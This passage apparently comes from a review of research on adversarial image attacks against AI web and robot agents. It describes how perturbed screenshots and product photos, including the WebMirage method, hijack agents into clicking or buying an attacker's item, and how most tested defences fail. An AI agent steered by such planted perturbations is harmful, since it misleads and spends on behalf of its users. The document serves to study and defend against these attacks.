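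According to Wang, Bloch and colleagues, the computer converts pixel values using the colour profile for its type of monitor before the screenshot records them. This makes the attack difficult because the conversion gives the attacker no gradient, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the conversion and differentiated through that network instead.

They then used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to make the agent click at a chosen point. The loss covers sample user requests and made-up histories of earlier actions, since the attacker doesn't know what the agent has done. The tests used copies of 212 real web pages and 500 synthetic pages, with agents built on five open models.

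The attack succeeded in 96.3% to 97.5% of tests, depending on the model, while the most effective pop-up with written instructions succeeded in 6.2% to 34.5%. The attack never worked when the researchers computed the perturbation on the screenshot and added it to the page without accounting for the colour conversion, partly because only a click at exactly the right coordinates counted as a success.

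Rewording the request made little difference. For one model on one set of pages, the attack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 95.7%. Perturbations designed for several types of monitor succeeded slightly less often, because they were limited to the part of the page that all the monitors display.

### One photo among many

A seller who uploads a perturbed photo can't choose where it will appear or which products will surround it. If the agent labels four products A to D, the label on the seller's product may also change from B to D when the page reloads. A perturbation that always makes the model answer "B" would then make the agent select someone else's product.

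*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack designed for this situation. It perturbs a single image with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. During optimisation, it places the image in different positions among different competing images, recomputes the labels each time, and targets whichever label belongs to the attacker's image. Because no single label is correct on every page, the perturbation has to make the model choose the image itself.

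WebMirage also shortens the target output. A web agent's response often includes an explanation that the agent's program discards. Han, Li and colleagues traced how the program processes the response, identified the tokens that determine the command, and computed the loss only on those tokens. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5.

They tested the attack on 2,250 shopping, booking and hiring tasks in which the agent, without the attack, succeeded and chose something other than the attacker's item. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the browser clicked on the attacker's item. SeeAct and WebVoyager are general web agents, and VisualWebArena is a test environment with a simulated shop. EIA adds written instructions to the page, VWA-Adv perturbs the image to change the model's description or reasoning, and Chameleon perturbs the image to produce one fixed command.

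| Agent | EIA | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 90.0 |
| WebVoyager | 5.0 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 85.4 |
| VisualWebArena, elements listed as text | 9.6 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 96.2 |
| VisualWebArena, elements marked on the screenshot | 4.8 | 9.3 | 16.6 | 95.8 |

WebMirage averaged 91.9% and Chameleon 17.4%. WebMirage still averaged 70.4% when it had to produce the full response instead of the selected tokens, so most of its lead over Chameleon seems to come from the varied pages and updated labels. Han, Li and colleagues adapted the older attacks to a task those attacks were not designed for, so the older attacks may work better elsewhere than the gap suggests.

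The table covers page arrangements that the attacker used during optimisation. On new arrangements, WebMirage's success rate with SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 8.1 points, depending on the type of site and the model. In a harder test with four suitable products, where both the neighbours and the position changed, success fell to 80.0% when the position changed most.

The attack worked least well on home-service sites, where between 69% and 80% of attempts succeeded. Their pages often show smaller photos, which give the attacker fewer pixels to change. Users there also tend to ask for qualities such as experience, which a photo doesn't show. Success rose with the limit on pixel changes. On retail sites, it averaged 73.2% at eight grey levels, 93.8% at 16 and 98.9% at 32.

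After choosing the attacker's item, SeeAct usually completed the purchase or booking, and it did so in 86.9% of all tasks. Page-loading errors, pop-ups and login screens caused most of the remaining failures.

Han, Li and colleagues used 13 real websites, but they swapped one image for an adversarial photo inside their own browser instead of uploading it. They did this to avoid harming users. The tests therefore omit any processing that sites apply to uploaded photos, and many sites compress and resize them.

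### Transfer to other models

The models attacked in all seven studies have published weights. DURA's black-box version doesn't need the weights, but Han, Yao and colleagues tested it only on open robot models.

To attack a closed commercial model without querying it, an attacker would have to rely on a perturbation transferring from an open model. *EnvInjection* did not test such transfer. Aichberger and colleagues computed one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 at once. They report separate results for two of these versions, and the patch succeeded at least 92% of the time on both. It failed on a fourth version, although it made the target output slightly more probable.

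WebMirage's success rate was 81.2% to 93.5% when it was transferred to an updated or modified version of the original model, but only 4.5% to 23.8% when it was transferred to a model from a different family. Versions of the same model largely share their vision encoders. A closed model built on a published encoder may therefore be more exposed than one trained separately, though none of these studies tested that.

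Huang and colleagues' perturbations transferred more easily between Atari agents, but those attacks only had to make the agent play badly. An attacker targeting a web agent needs it to make a particular click or issue a particular command, so a perturbation that only confuses the model it is transferred to isn't enough.

### What the defences achieved

Han, Li and colleagues also tested existing defences against WebMirage. The table shows, in per cent, how often the agent completed its task without an attack and how often the attack succeeded. The agent starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that it had completed.

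| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| JPEG compression | 89.3 | 75.2 |
| Slight blur | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| WebSentinel, which looks for instructions hidden in text | 98.6 | 86.5 |
| Comparison with independent image captions | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action | 100.0 | 91.9 |

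The stronger noise halved the attack's success, but mostly by making the agent worse at its tasks even without an attack. With this noise, attack success was 78% of the clean completion rate, compared with 92% without a defence. The compression result also roughly indicates what might happen if a website compressed the photo after upload. The researchers finalised each perturbation before testing it, so an attacker who included blur or compression in the optimisation would probably do better.

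A defence designed specifically against WebMirage replaces labels such as A or B with random six-character codes at every step. On SeeAct's retail tasks, this cut the attack's success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but even without an attack, the defended agent completed only 15.9% of its tasks. The models evidently had trouble using the codes. Training them to do so might restore their accuracy, but it might also make the attack more successful again.

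Xu and colleagues retrained the vision encoder of OpenVLA, a robot model, so that its features stay the same when an EDPA patch appears. The failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 65.8%, while failures without a patch rose by only 1.5 points, to 26.8%. Under UADA, an attack that uses the whole model, the retrained model still failed 78.3% of the time.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate check that receives the user's request and the planned action but no image, so that a perturbation can't influence it. Such a check might block a command to open a pornographic website when the user had asked for a summary of recent posts. It would be less likely to block the result of a WebMirage attack, which is an ordinary click on a product of the kind the user wanted, and WebGuard blocked none of those clicks.
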